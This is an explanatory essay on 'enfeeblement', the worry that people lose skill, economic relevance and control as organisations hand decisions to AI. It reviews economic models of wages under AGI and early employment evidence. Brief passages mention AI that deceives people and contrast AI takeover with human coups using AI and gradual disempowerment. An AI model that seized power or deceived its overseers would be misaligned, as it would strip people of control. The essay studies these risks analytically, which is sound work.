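# Enfeeblement: whether people lose economic relevance and control as organisations cede decisions to AI

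## What is enfeeblement, and how does the argument run?

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), enfeeblement means people's loss of skill, knowledge and self-government through reliance on AI. It is unusual among AI risks because it can happen even when every system works properly and does what its owner asked. People keep handing over work and decisions until they can no longer take them back.

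Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put the argument in a compact form. Both are machine-learning researchers, and they wrote the paper as a guide for colleagues who want to know how their work bears on existential risk, meaning a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They list eight "speculative" hazards, among them weaponised AI and AI that deceives people. Enfeeblement gets one sentence in the main text and six in an appendix. In the main text, know-how erodes as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends on machines completely. The appendix has the steps that lead there. Numbered, they run as follows:

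1. As AI approaches human-level ability, it does more and more kinds of work faster and more cheaply than people do.
2. The world speeds up, and organisations voluntarily cede control to AI systems in order to keep up.
3. People may become economically irrelevant as a result.
4. Once AI has automated much of an industry, displaced people may find it hard to get back in.
5. People then have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills, and grow feeble.
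6. Along the way, people have less control of the future.

Hendrycks and Mazeika add that such a world would be morally undesirable on objective list theory, the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Only the first step of the argument is an unqualified prediction. Nearly everything after it is qualified with "may" or "could", and they attach no probabilities. The one work they cite in the paragraph supports the moral judgment but none of the steps.

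How much the appendix's hypothesis requires depends on whether each step can happen only if the previous one has. If so, and if each step then had a four-in-five chance, the probability of losing control at the end would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%, and a sceptic could refute the hypothesis by ruling out any single step. But earlier in the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against picturing a failure as a line of events that starts from one root cause, since real systems are full of feedback loops. An example helps show which steps depend on which others.

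### One firm, and the basic terms

Suppose an insurer with forty people in its claims department buys software that reads claim forms and repair bills and fills in the file, which ten clerks used to do by hand. The firm has automated a task, but handlers still judge every claim. The ten clerks are displaced workers, meaning they lost their jobs because the jobs disappeared, not because of anything they did. Their concern now is re-entry, or whether they can get back into comparable work.

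Next, the software starts to recommend whether to pay. A handler looks at each recommendation before any money moves. This is human review, a person's check of an AI system's output before it takes effect. The check is only as good as the handler's attention. People tend to accept a machine's advice without enough checking (usually called automation bias), and a handler has little time to check when competing firms settle claims within the hour. After a while she approves whatever the software recommends. The firm notices that she never overrules it and drops the review for claims under €5,000. The firm has now ceded a decision, meaning that an AI system settles a matter that a person in the organisation used to settle. Arguably it had done so months earlier, when the handler still had formal authority, the right to decide, but had already lost real authority, effective control over the outcome.

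A few years on, AI systems run the whole department, including the letters, the fraud checks and the appeals. One manager remains. He may switch the systems off whenever he likes, but he would then have several thousand open claims and nobody who knows how to assess them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On this account, the organisation must be able to reverse the delegation in practice, as well as having a nominal right to do so.

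The share of the insurer's income that goes to wages has also fallen, say from 60 to 35 of every 100 euros it earns after paying claims. More now goes to shareholders and to the companies that rent out compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run. The comparable figure for a whole country is the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work rather than going to owners of capital. One insurer barely affects it. The clerks may find jobs elsewhere, and customers with cheaper policies will spend what they save, quite possibly on things that people make. Economic irrelevance is a far stronger condition, in which output across the economy hardly depends on human work and labour earns a negligible share of income.

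Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the work that people do, could bring a whole economy to that point if anything could. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers the term "general-purpose AI", which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines as systems that could quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people perform well. The ten clerks could retrain for other work if a machine could only read forms, but a machine that learns new jobs as fast as they appear may already be doing whatever the clerks retrain for.

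### Which steps need which

Three of the six steps are economic: AI does work more cheaply, output stops depending on people, and displaced workers struggle to return. The weakening incentive to learn is psychological, and the loss of control over the future is political. Ceding decisions is partly economic and partly political, because organisations do it for commercial reasons but it transfers power to AI.

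People can lose control while keeping their jobs. The insurer's handler was still employed while she approved claims without reading them, and a ministry or an army could also cede its decisions to AI without dismissing anyone. Showing that human labour will always earn a decent wage would therefore answer the claim about economic irrelevance, but not the claim about ceded decisions.

Skills can also suffer without unemployment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which Liu and colleagues had people work on fraction problems and reading passages with an AI assistant, then took the assistant away without warning. On the fractions, these participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who never had the assistant. They also gave up on more problems. But a lower score once the help stops is far from a population forgetting how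 to do arithmetic, and the higher rate of giving up suggests that part of the drop was in persistence rather than knowledge.

It also seems possible for people to lose economic relevance without ceding control. A country could let machines do nearly all its work while people lived on dividends or state payments, voted as before, and still made every decision that matters. Such an arrangement may not last, but losing economic relevance and losing control are at least logically separate.

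If displaced workers can easily re-enter the workforce in new jobs, their irrelevance does not last, and most people keep a reason to learn. But the insurer still cannot assess a claim by hand, because the clerks who knew how have retrained for other work and will not return.

The argument doesn't require AI to do the work better than people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, includes overreliance, meaning trust in AI systems beyond their abilities, in its account of enfeeblement. People may hand a task to a system that does it worse than they would, simply because that takes less effort.

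This makes the argument harder to refute than a six-link chain, but also vaguer. One route to enfeeblement is through lost jobs and lost incentives, and another leads directly from ceded decisions to lost control. Anyone who says enfeeblement is likely needs to specify the route, because the evidence for the two is quite different.

### Where the idea comes from

The fear of enfeeblement is older than computers. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", published in 1909, describes a society that depends on a machine that eventually stops. As Russell retold the story in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, everyone has what they need, nobody has a useful job, and people spend their days giving lectures from a distance and listening to other people's.

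In 1951 Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Later writers cite the lecture for different arguments. Russell takes Turing to mean that machines pursuing badly chosen objectives would take over. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite it for something closer to a gradual loss of control, in which a machine economy can sustain and expand itself without people, who then have nothing to trade and so no leverage over it. The economist Wassily Leontief raised the economic half of the worry in 1952, when he forecast that "Labor will become less and less important", a line that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) quote with approval in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

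The name "enfeeblement" comes from Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* appeared in 2019. As Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarises the book's version, AI systems take over more and more human work, and people gradually lose the knowledge and know-how that they need to maintain their own civilisation. They become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". (Rousse himself thinks that the deeper loss would be people's capacity to care about things.)

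Russell worries most about how skill passes from one generation to the next. In the interview he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and he thinks they did so because they had to. Grades, prizes and praise for learning grew up around that necessity, and he thinks they might decay very rapidly once it goes, unless people take steps to prevent it. This is conjecture, which he supports in the interview with Forster's story and the case of children raised by wolves, who grow up without speech or scientific curiosity. Neither is much evidence about a rich society with schools. Russell also doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He says a machine that properly served human preferences would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces.

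In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger list "human enfeeblement" in a typology of risks. They define it as people growing physically or mentally weaker because AI systems help them or interfere with them. They treat economic displacement as a separate risk, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika, two years later, presented the two as steps in a single argument.

The 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues expands the six-sentence argument from 2022 and changes parts of it. It puts more emphasis on competition, arguing that a company that declines to replace its staff with AI will fail, like a clothing firm that kept using manual looms. Poverty is no longer a necessary part of the argument, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to become dependent even if society provides for the unemployed. They also add a feedback loop in which AI makes the world faster and more complicated, and the only feasible way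 to cope is to rely on AI still more. People end up delegating nearly all intellectual work to AI, and eventually physical work too.

The two versions also differ on motive. In the 2022 version, organisations cede control "in order to keep up", and the 2023 version adds that people forfeit functions "out of convenience". The difference matters in practice because a rule that bound every competitor equally might relieve the pressure to keep up, but it would do little about a preference for less effort.

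### Three different losses under one name

"Enfeeblement" now has several meanings. Critch and Krueger use it to mean a weakening of bodies and minds, which tests of numeracy, literacy or attention span could detect in individuals.

Russell uses "enfeeblement" to mean the loss of know-how that belongs to a society more than to its individual members. Hardly anyone today could run a water-treatment plant, but nobody calls the population enfeebled, because some people can. The loss Russell fears occurs when too few people are left who can do such work, regardless of test scores.

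Hendrycks and Mazeika add self-government, and when discussing remedies they describe the hazard simply as reduced autonomy. Measuring that would mean checking whether people's decisions still change what happens. Grey and Segerie try to combine most of these ideas in a "gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency" through overdependence on AI, but they treat mass unemployment and the concentration of power separately, so their account of enfeeblement does not include economic irrelevance.

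These are separate quantities. People could be healthy and quick-witted without knowing how to keep the power on, or they could know how but have no say in who gets it. The trials with fractions provide evidence about mental weakening, a little about know-how, and hardly any about self-government.

Not every lost skill counts as enfeeblement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that delegation can be harmless when the delegate is reliable and the skill matters only in limited contexts. That seems right, so anyone who warns of enfeeblement needs to say which skills people will need again.

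Writers also disagree about why enfeeblement is bad. Russell considers it a disaster in its own right, alongside nuclear war and the loss of a habitable biosphere. Critch and Krueger call it a serious risk to the value of human society, but their report is about extinction and expressly excludes futures in which people survive without flourishing. They list enfeeblement because it could make extinction more likely.

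### Takeover, coups and gradual disempowerment

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three related dangers. In an AI takeover, AI systems actively seize power. In the second case, a group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else. In the third, the spread of AI makes the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and to shape what happens. Bales's subject is takeover, and he mentions the third case only in passing, but it is the nearest to enfeeblement because nobody seizes power. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the same contrast when they describe a gradual slide into dependence rather than a violent coup.

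The distinction affects what would count as a solution. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects several dozen definitions of the "control problem" and condenses them into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Most of the definitions concern whether the machine does what people want and whether they can restrain it. The insurer's claims system would pass both tests, because it does what the firm wants and the manager can switch it off. Better-behaved AI might even speed up enfeeblement, because people have less reason to withhold work from a system they can trust.

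Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as these cease to depend on people, is harder to distinguish from enfeeblement. It can happen to people who remain as skilled as ever. For example, a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour may not have to listen to them, even if they are still excellent engineers and well-read voters.

The reverse is also possible. Voters could own the machines and have the power to command them, but no longer know enough to do it well. Robert Wiblin, an interviewer at 80,000 Hours, asked how children who never have to do anything and don't expect to need a job would become informed enough to work out what they want AI to do.

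A slow and peaceful slide into enfeeblement could still end violently, and an enfeebled society would be bad at preventing an AI takeover. Critch and Krueger worry that people and institutions with impaired judgement will mismanage the hazardous technologies that earlier generations left them, and will either fail to recognise a dangerous AI system or release one by accident.

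## Could AI make human work economically irrelevant?

Hendrycks and Mazeika expect that people may become economically irrelevant once AI does most work faster and more cheaply than humans do. How capable AI will become is an empirical question, but economists have built models of what would follow if it could do everything. In these models, whether output still depends on people is a separate question from whether people still earn a decent wage, because human work can shrink to almost nothing as a share of the economy while hourly pay for it holds steady or even rises.

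### The task model

In the task model, output comes from many separate tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. For the insurer, these tasks would include reading forms, judging claims and writing to customers. At any given time, machines can do some of the tasks and only people can do the rest. Automation lets machines do a task that only people could do before.

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It displaces workers, whose competition for the remaining tasks lowers the pay for that work. But it also makes the automated tasks cheap and plentiful, which raises the value of the work that still needs a person. An insurer whose software reads forms in seconds, for example, has a long queue of claims to judge, so a good claims handler is worth more to it than before.

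The strength of the second effect depends on how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements. More form-reading then helps an insurer little if it is short of judgment, and the scarce task takes a growing share of its budget.

### Wages can fall before AI does everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a model of complementary tasks to work out what happens to wages as automation nears completion. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them, and automation moves up the ranking over time. For simplicity, they assume that a unit of capital does as much in any automated task as a unit of labour.

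A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital when labour is the scarcer input. Labour is scarcer if, with the economy's capital divided evenly among the automated tasks and its labour evenly among the others, each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. As more tasks are automated, capital per automated task falls and labour per human task rises. Once the two amounts are equal, labour is no longer scarcer. Any further automation sends some workers back to tasks that machines can also do, where a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

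If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, labour stops being scarce once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. Wages start to fall before that point. When tasks are strongly complementary, Korinek and Suh find that wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. When the fall ends, only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks, but this no longer keeps their wages up.

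In that example the amount of capital is fixed. If people build more machines as automation advances, labour stays scarce for longer, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their long-run analysis, the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and wages collapse if that percentage is higher than the rate at which capital can keep growing. With the parameter values they chose for their simulations, that threshold is 18% a year. In their business-as-usual scenario, the fraction shrinks by 1% a year and wages rise for ever. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow but output grows faster, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Korinek and Suh write that the share tends to one in this range, but that looks like a slip, because it contradicts their own growth rates.

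All this assumes that some tasks always remain too complex for machines. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people save. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to get there, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. In one where they take five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulated a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but they start growing again by about the ninth year because the economy has built enough capital.

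How bad a wage collapse is depends on whether the final wage is compared with its peak or with its level without machines. In the example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, the wage rises almost sevenfold, then falls back to exactly what it would be if machines did nothing.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more interested in where the economy ends up than in how it gets there. His model has two premises. The first is that AGI arrives, in the sense that for every kind of work some finite amount of compute can replace a person. If it takes α units of compute to replace one unit of human work in a task, the amount of that task that gets done is

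X = L + Q/α

where L is the labour and Q the compute that go into it. For physical work, Q includes the energy to run machines. The premise allows α to be enormous, so AGI makes it possible to automate everything without making it worthwhile. The second premise is that the total supply of compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs to keep growing. More exactly, if output grows without limit, either the amount of this work or the value of an extra unit of it must also grow without limit. He suggests food, energy, infrastructure, science and national security as likely examples. Supplementary work is everything else. The economy can grow without limit on a fixed amount of it, and its price stays bounded. His candidates include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and judicial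 work, and he suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

Under the two premises, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people repaired the power grid. Compute and everything it produces keep growing, but the number of repairers doesn't, so an extra hour of repair becomes more and more valuable. Eventually it is worth more than anything else the economy could do with the α units of compute needed to replace the repairer, and firms move compute into grid repair. People may carry on repairing the grid alongside the machines, but their number no longer limits economic growth. The value of supplementary work never rises like this, so firms may leave some of it to people permanently.

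This changes the way people and machines combine. Before AGI they need each other, and without people nothing gets produced. Afterwards, in the simplest case where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total compute, A is the output from one unit of it, and H is the compute that it would take to replace the whole workforce. People have become a small extra supply of computing.

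Suppose the compute that could replace an accountant for an hour would earn €30 in some other use. No firm will pay her more than €30, because it could use the compute instead, and if a firm offers less, a rival will outbid it in order to free compute for the other use. Her wage therefore settles at €30. People in supplementary work that firms haven't automated earn less than the cost of replacing them, since at any higher wage firms would automate the work. These limits on wages don't rise as the economy grows, because Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. An extra unit of compute is then worth as much in a large economy as in a small one. Output grows as fast as compute while the accountant still earns €30, so the labour share tends to zero.

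Restrepo stresses that this does not make workers poor. If a representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before it existed, they would produce as much per head as people did then, assuming constant returns to scale. If that were more than they earned outside, they would already be working there in a competitive economy. So total wages cannot be lower with AGI than before it, and on average people may well earn more. This holds even though half the workforce in the economy he describes could quit and hardly affect output (hence the paper's title).

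Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute at all, but today's workers already use a great deal of it. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, and cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over people's most expert tasks. Restrepo and his critics could both be right, because in Korinek and Suh's example the final wage is no lower than in an economy without machines, but 85% lower than at its peak. Restrepo's result rules out wages ending below the no-machine level, but it doesn't rule out a fall from the peak, which people working now would care about.

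He discusses how the transition might go. If compute is the constraint, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Some workers' wages then drop suddenly, while workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn large temporary premiums. In this second case, a skill always loses value on the day AI can do the last task that depends on it.

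### How much compute would it take?

In Restrepo's model, the labour share of income can be no larger than human compute as a fraction of all compute, human and machine. He estimates that today's computers can together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a single human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. The upper bound falls to one half when machines have as much compute as all 8 billion human brains together.

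| Operations per second per brain | 8 billion brains | Growth needed from 10²¹ | Growth needed from 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 80,000-fold | 8,000-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 8 million-fold | 800,000-fold |

The last column is there because Restrepo's figure for current compute rests on an estimate from early 2023. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites roughly 10²² for the world's AI compute in 2025. That number comes from another dataset, which may not cover the same machines, but an increase of that size would not be surprising.

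By Restrepo's figures, the world's compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and about a thousandfold again by 2023. If compute kept growing at the 2007–2023 pace, the 80,000-fold increase would take about 26 years from 2023 and the 8 million-fold increase about 37. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this pace will continue. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. Gains have held up better in the chips that AI uses, but those chips face the same physical limits. Without gains in efficiency, spending has to rise in proportion to compute.

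The calculation counts every living person as a worker and assumes that replacing a worker takes as much compute as a whole brain uses. The second assumption matters more. If 10¹³ operations a second were enough to replace someone, compute would have to grow only 80-fold from Restrepo's starting point. Better algorithms also reduce the growth needed, because they lower the compute that a given task requires. The bound applies only to an economy with AGI. It is above 99.99% today, which doesn't help estimate the actual labour share.

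A labour share of one half would not make people irrelevant in any case. To bring the bound down to 1%, compute would have to grow about a hundred times further, which means 8 million-fold on the low brain estimate and 800 million-fold on the high one. (Readers of Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, may think that this has already happened, because the article gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined. Restrepo's figure is for one brain.)

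### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by doing what it is least bad at. Noah Smith applies the principle to AGI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 blog post that he republished with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it for medicine gives up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient.

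The example also shows how far her pay can rise. Suppose that five of her appointments are worth one of the AI's. If the price of an AI appointment reached $2,000, the owners of compute would start moving it from engineering into medicine, so she can never charge more than $400, which is Restrepo's cap again. She gets richer only if the other uses of compute become more valuable. Smith thinks they will, without limit, because people in a richer society want more of everything that AI can do. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute instead settles at a constant. Smith doesn't explain why an extra unit should keep gaining value as the supply multiplies, when abundance normally makes things cheaper.

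Restrepo also thinks that people misremember the textbook case. In David Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but the other need not. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs then set the prices at which the small country trades. With AGI, the data centres would correspond to the large country and people to the small one, so the data centres' costs would set the prices at which people trade.

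So comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to offer, but not how much they are paid for it. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that wages could fall below the cost of food. His argument depends on there being an essential resource, such as land or energy, that investment cannot expand. Suppose land receives a share c of all income. In the standard production function he uses, if AGI multiplies the effective workforce and capital by m while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by m^−c. If c is 10%, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter.

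On those numbers the fall is slow, and technology could easily make up for it. Barnett agrees that AGI might speed up innovation enough to raise wages for many years, but he doesn't think innovation can continue for ever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AGIs pushes wages down, and wages can fall below what people need to live on. In a purely human economy, starvation would eventually make workers scarce again. But AGIs need only energy, possibly less than a person does, so they would keep working at wages too low to keep people alive.

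Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, since his equations show the direction wages move if land runs short and technology stalls, but not when. Korinek and Suh found a faster decline when they added a fixed resource with a 10% share to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25. But automation was the only kind of technical progress in that simulation. In another, without the fixed resource, they let AI automate research, and wages rose sharply. They did not model a fixed resource and automated research together, though they think fixed resources would probably hold back research eventually, as well as production.

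Smith's position is closer to Barnett's than the titles suggest. In 2026 he clarified that comparative advantage will secure good jobs for people if something limits AI without also limiting people. A shortage of compute would meet that condition, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too and the owners of AI could outbid them for it. Smith expects the cost of chip factories, which has doubled every four years, to keep compute scarce, and he wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and power. Barnett remains broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, state payments or charity. How secure that support would be depends on who owns the compute and who holds political power.

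### Are people like horses?

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but the car made most of them redundant. Smith argues that this happened because horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and both became more valuable in other uses. If so, the horse analogy is a special case of Barnett's argument, and how far it applies to people depends on land and energy.

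Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives a different answer. He argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one engine replaced about the same number of horses whatever the job. An AI, by contrast, might replace a thousand software engineers but only two economists. In labour market studies, even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes. When two kinds of worker differ like this, having more of one lets the other specialise and produce more. Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. People also own the machines, so they will spend part of the gains on things that other people make.

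The first of these points doesn't overturn Restrepo's result, because his model already allows for it. His α differs from task to task, so his AGI is not a perfect substitute for people in Tabarrok's sense, and his workers specialise in whatever takes the most compute to replace. Their wages still hit a cap and their share of income still tends to zero. The result holds as long as machines can do each task with a finite amount of compute. Tabarrok's argument better supports the claim that wages will stay positive, which Restrepo also expects. Tabarrok himself says that more physical output per worker doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make may fall faster than their output rises.

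He also describes two ways he could be wrong. Robotics could advance while AI's intelligence stalls, and the resulting robots would be fairly expensive, match human ability, and replace workers without making anyone much richer. Or AI could create something that people can't produce and that absorbs most of their income, such as status goods in a virtual world where they spend most of their lives.

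### Work that machines cannot take over

Restrepo's first premise would fail if some essential task had no finite α. Bara thinks physical work may include such tasks. Perception and movement have long been harder for computers than arithmetic or logic, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Bara divides the economy into mental and physical work and assumes each always receives a fixed share of income. If machines can never do an essential part of the physical work, then labour keeps the physical share however much compute there is.

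This is correct, but most of the result comes from the assumptions. Bara fixes the income shares in advance, and his result requires the physical tasks to be impossible for machines, not just expensive. In his numerical example they are only expensive, and machines take them over after about 92 years. That figure deserves no weight, because Bara cites 10²² as operations per second but uses it as operations per year, and his workforce amounts to only half a million full-time workers. He does show that a single permanent human bottleneck can be enough to keep labour's share above zero.

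People might also prefer that a person do the work, even if a machine could. A therapy patient may value the human touch, but Restrepo asks whether that patient would turn down an AI that matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human, so he treats the preference as a high α. On this view, hospitality and live performance may stay human because replacing the people would cost more than it is worth. That preserves jobs in those fields, but their pay remains below the cap.

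The argument is less convincing for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for, so it is hard to say how much compute would be equivalent to an athlete. But they note that this need not hold back growth, because the economy can expand without limit as long as machines do enough of the other tasks. AI that falls short of Restrepo's definition of AGI may be able to do enough of them.

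The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects this kind of demand to be large. He predicts that a "relational sector" will grow, in which part of the value of a good or service is that a human provided it. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he argues, people will spend more of their income in this sector, and workers will move there as they once moved from farms to factories and offices. According to Fortune (2026), he relies on a finding that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors.

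This is a serious challenge to Restrepo, because he assumes constant returns in tastes as well as technology. Growing richer does not by itself change what people in his model want, an assumption that Thompson and colleagues criticise. If people instead always spent a fifth of their income on services that only a person can provide, and all of it went to the workers, the labour share could never fall below 20%, however much compute there was.

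Whether people would spend like that is uncertain. The historical finding shows that richer people want different things, but not that they want people to supply them. Machines could not do most of the service work that farm workers moved into, so customers could seldom choose a machine over a person. Korinek and Suh discuss jobs that society might reserve for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of these could keep wages growing under full AGI. They add that the reservation might not last, because it would be hard to insist on human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and a customer might be unable to tell a good enough robot from a person.

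Reserving work by law can be expensive too. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that slows automation to the pace that maximises wage growth. In the simulation, wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all the output it could have had.

### Weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, accept that AI may become very capable but expect its economic effects to come slowly. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which failure at one weak link spoils the work done on the others. In the task model, this means an elasticity of substitution below 1. If it is one half, for instance, an unlimited free supply of a task that takes 2% of spending raises output by only about 2%, because everything else is as scarce as before. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic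 Future*, concludes that growth cannot accelerate much until machines perform the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

Forecasts from this approach vary widely with their assumptions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Jones and Tonetti base their estimates on American data since the 1950s and mark the paper as preliminary. Past data can show how strongly tasks depended on each other, but not how quickly AI will learn the remaining ones.

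Weak links are a reason to doubt that human work will become irrelevant quickly, but they don't rule out the end state that Restrepo describes. While a few tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, and whoever can do them earns a great deal. Korinek and Suh assume the same complementarity between tasks. In their examples, stronger complementarity combined with more capital keeps wages rising until machines can do a larger share of the work, but makes the eventual fall steeper. Good wages during most of the transition would therefore be weak evidence that people will stay economically relevant.

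## How much human work has AI replaced so far?

By the middle of 2026, AI had replaced little human work in total. American payrolls show no widespread loss of jobs. Firms are hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

People often confuse three quantities when they argue about how much work AI has replaced: what AI can do in a test, how much firms use it, and what happens to jobs and pay. For example, an insurer's software might judge 90% of sample claims correctly, but the insurer might use it for only 20% of its claims and give its clerks other work without dismissing any of them.

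### Capability and use

AI's test scores have risen very fast. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% on software engineering benchmarks between 2023 and 2024. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks, on which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved since, so both figures are out of date.

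But a test supplies a well-defined task and everything needed to complete it, and ordinary work often lacks both. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) mentions a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI coding tools made experienced programmers 19% less productive. Other studies of such tools found productivity gains of 35–40%.

Estimates of how much people use AI depend on what counts as use. Surveys put adoption among American workers at close to 50%, but someone who tried a chatbot once may count the same as someone who uses it all day. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in eleven occupations picked because chatbots suit the work. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one on the job and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for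 them and trained people to use them, 93% had used one, but only 28% did so daily. Firms have become more committed since then, with median monthly spending on AI per employee doubling since the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs to AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then compared the groups' employment growth since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

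Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If exposed jobs had kept pace, the index for these young workers would stand at 110. It stands at 89, which is 19% lower. Older workers show no comparable gap. (Press reports often give 16%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper and a different method. On the current measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened.)

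The gap comes from hiring. Young people in exposed jobs now leave or lose them less often than in 2022, but firms hire fewer young people into them. So most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than displaced. There may be exceptions, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed work.

The 19% gap applies to a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would make up at most about 1.2% of employment at these firms. This estimate covers only whole jobs, and AI may have taken over many more tasks within jobs that still exist.

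The best reason to suspect that AI is causing the declines is that they vary with how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its Claude models to do a task for them or to help them do it. In occupations where a larger share of use is asking Claude to do the task, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has grown more slowly, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that share. Asking for help has no such association for young workers, and is associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson's explanation, in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), is that language models learn what people have written down, which overlaps heavily with what new graduates know. Experienced workers also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down.

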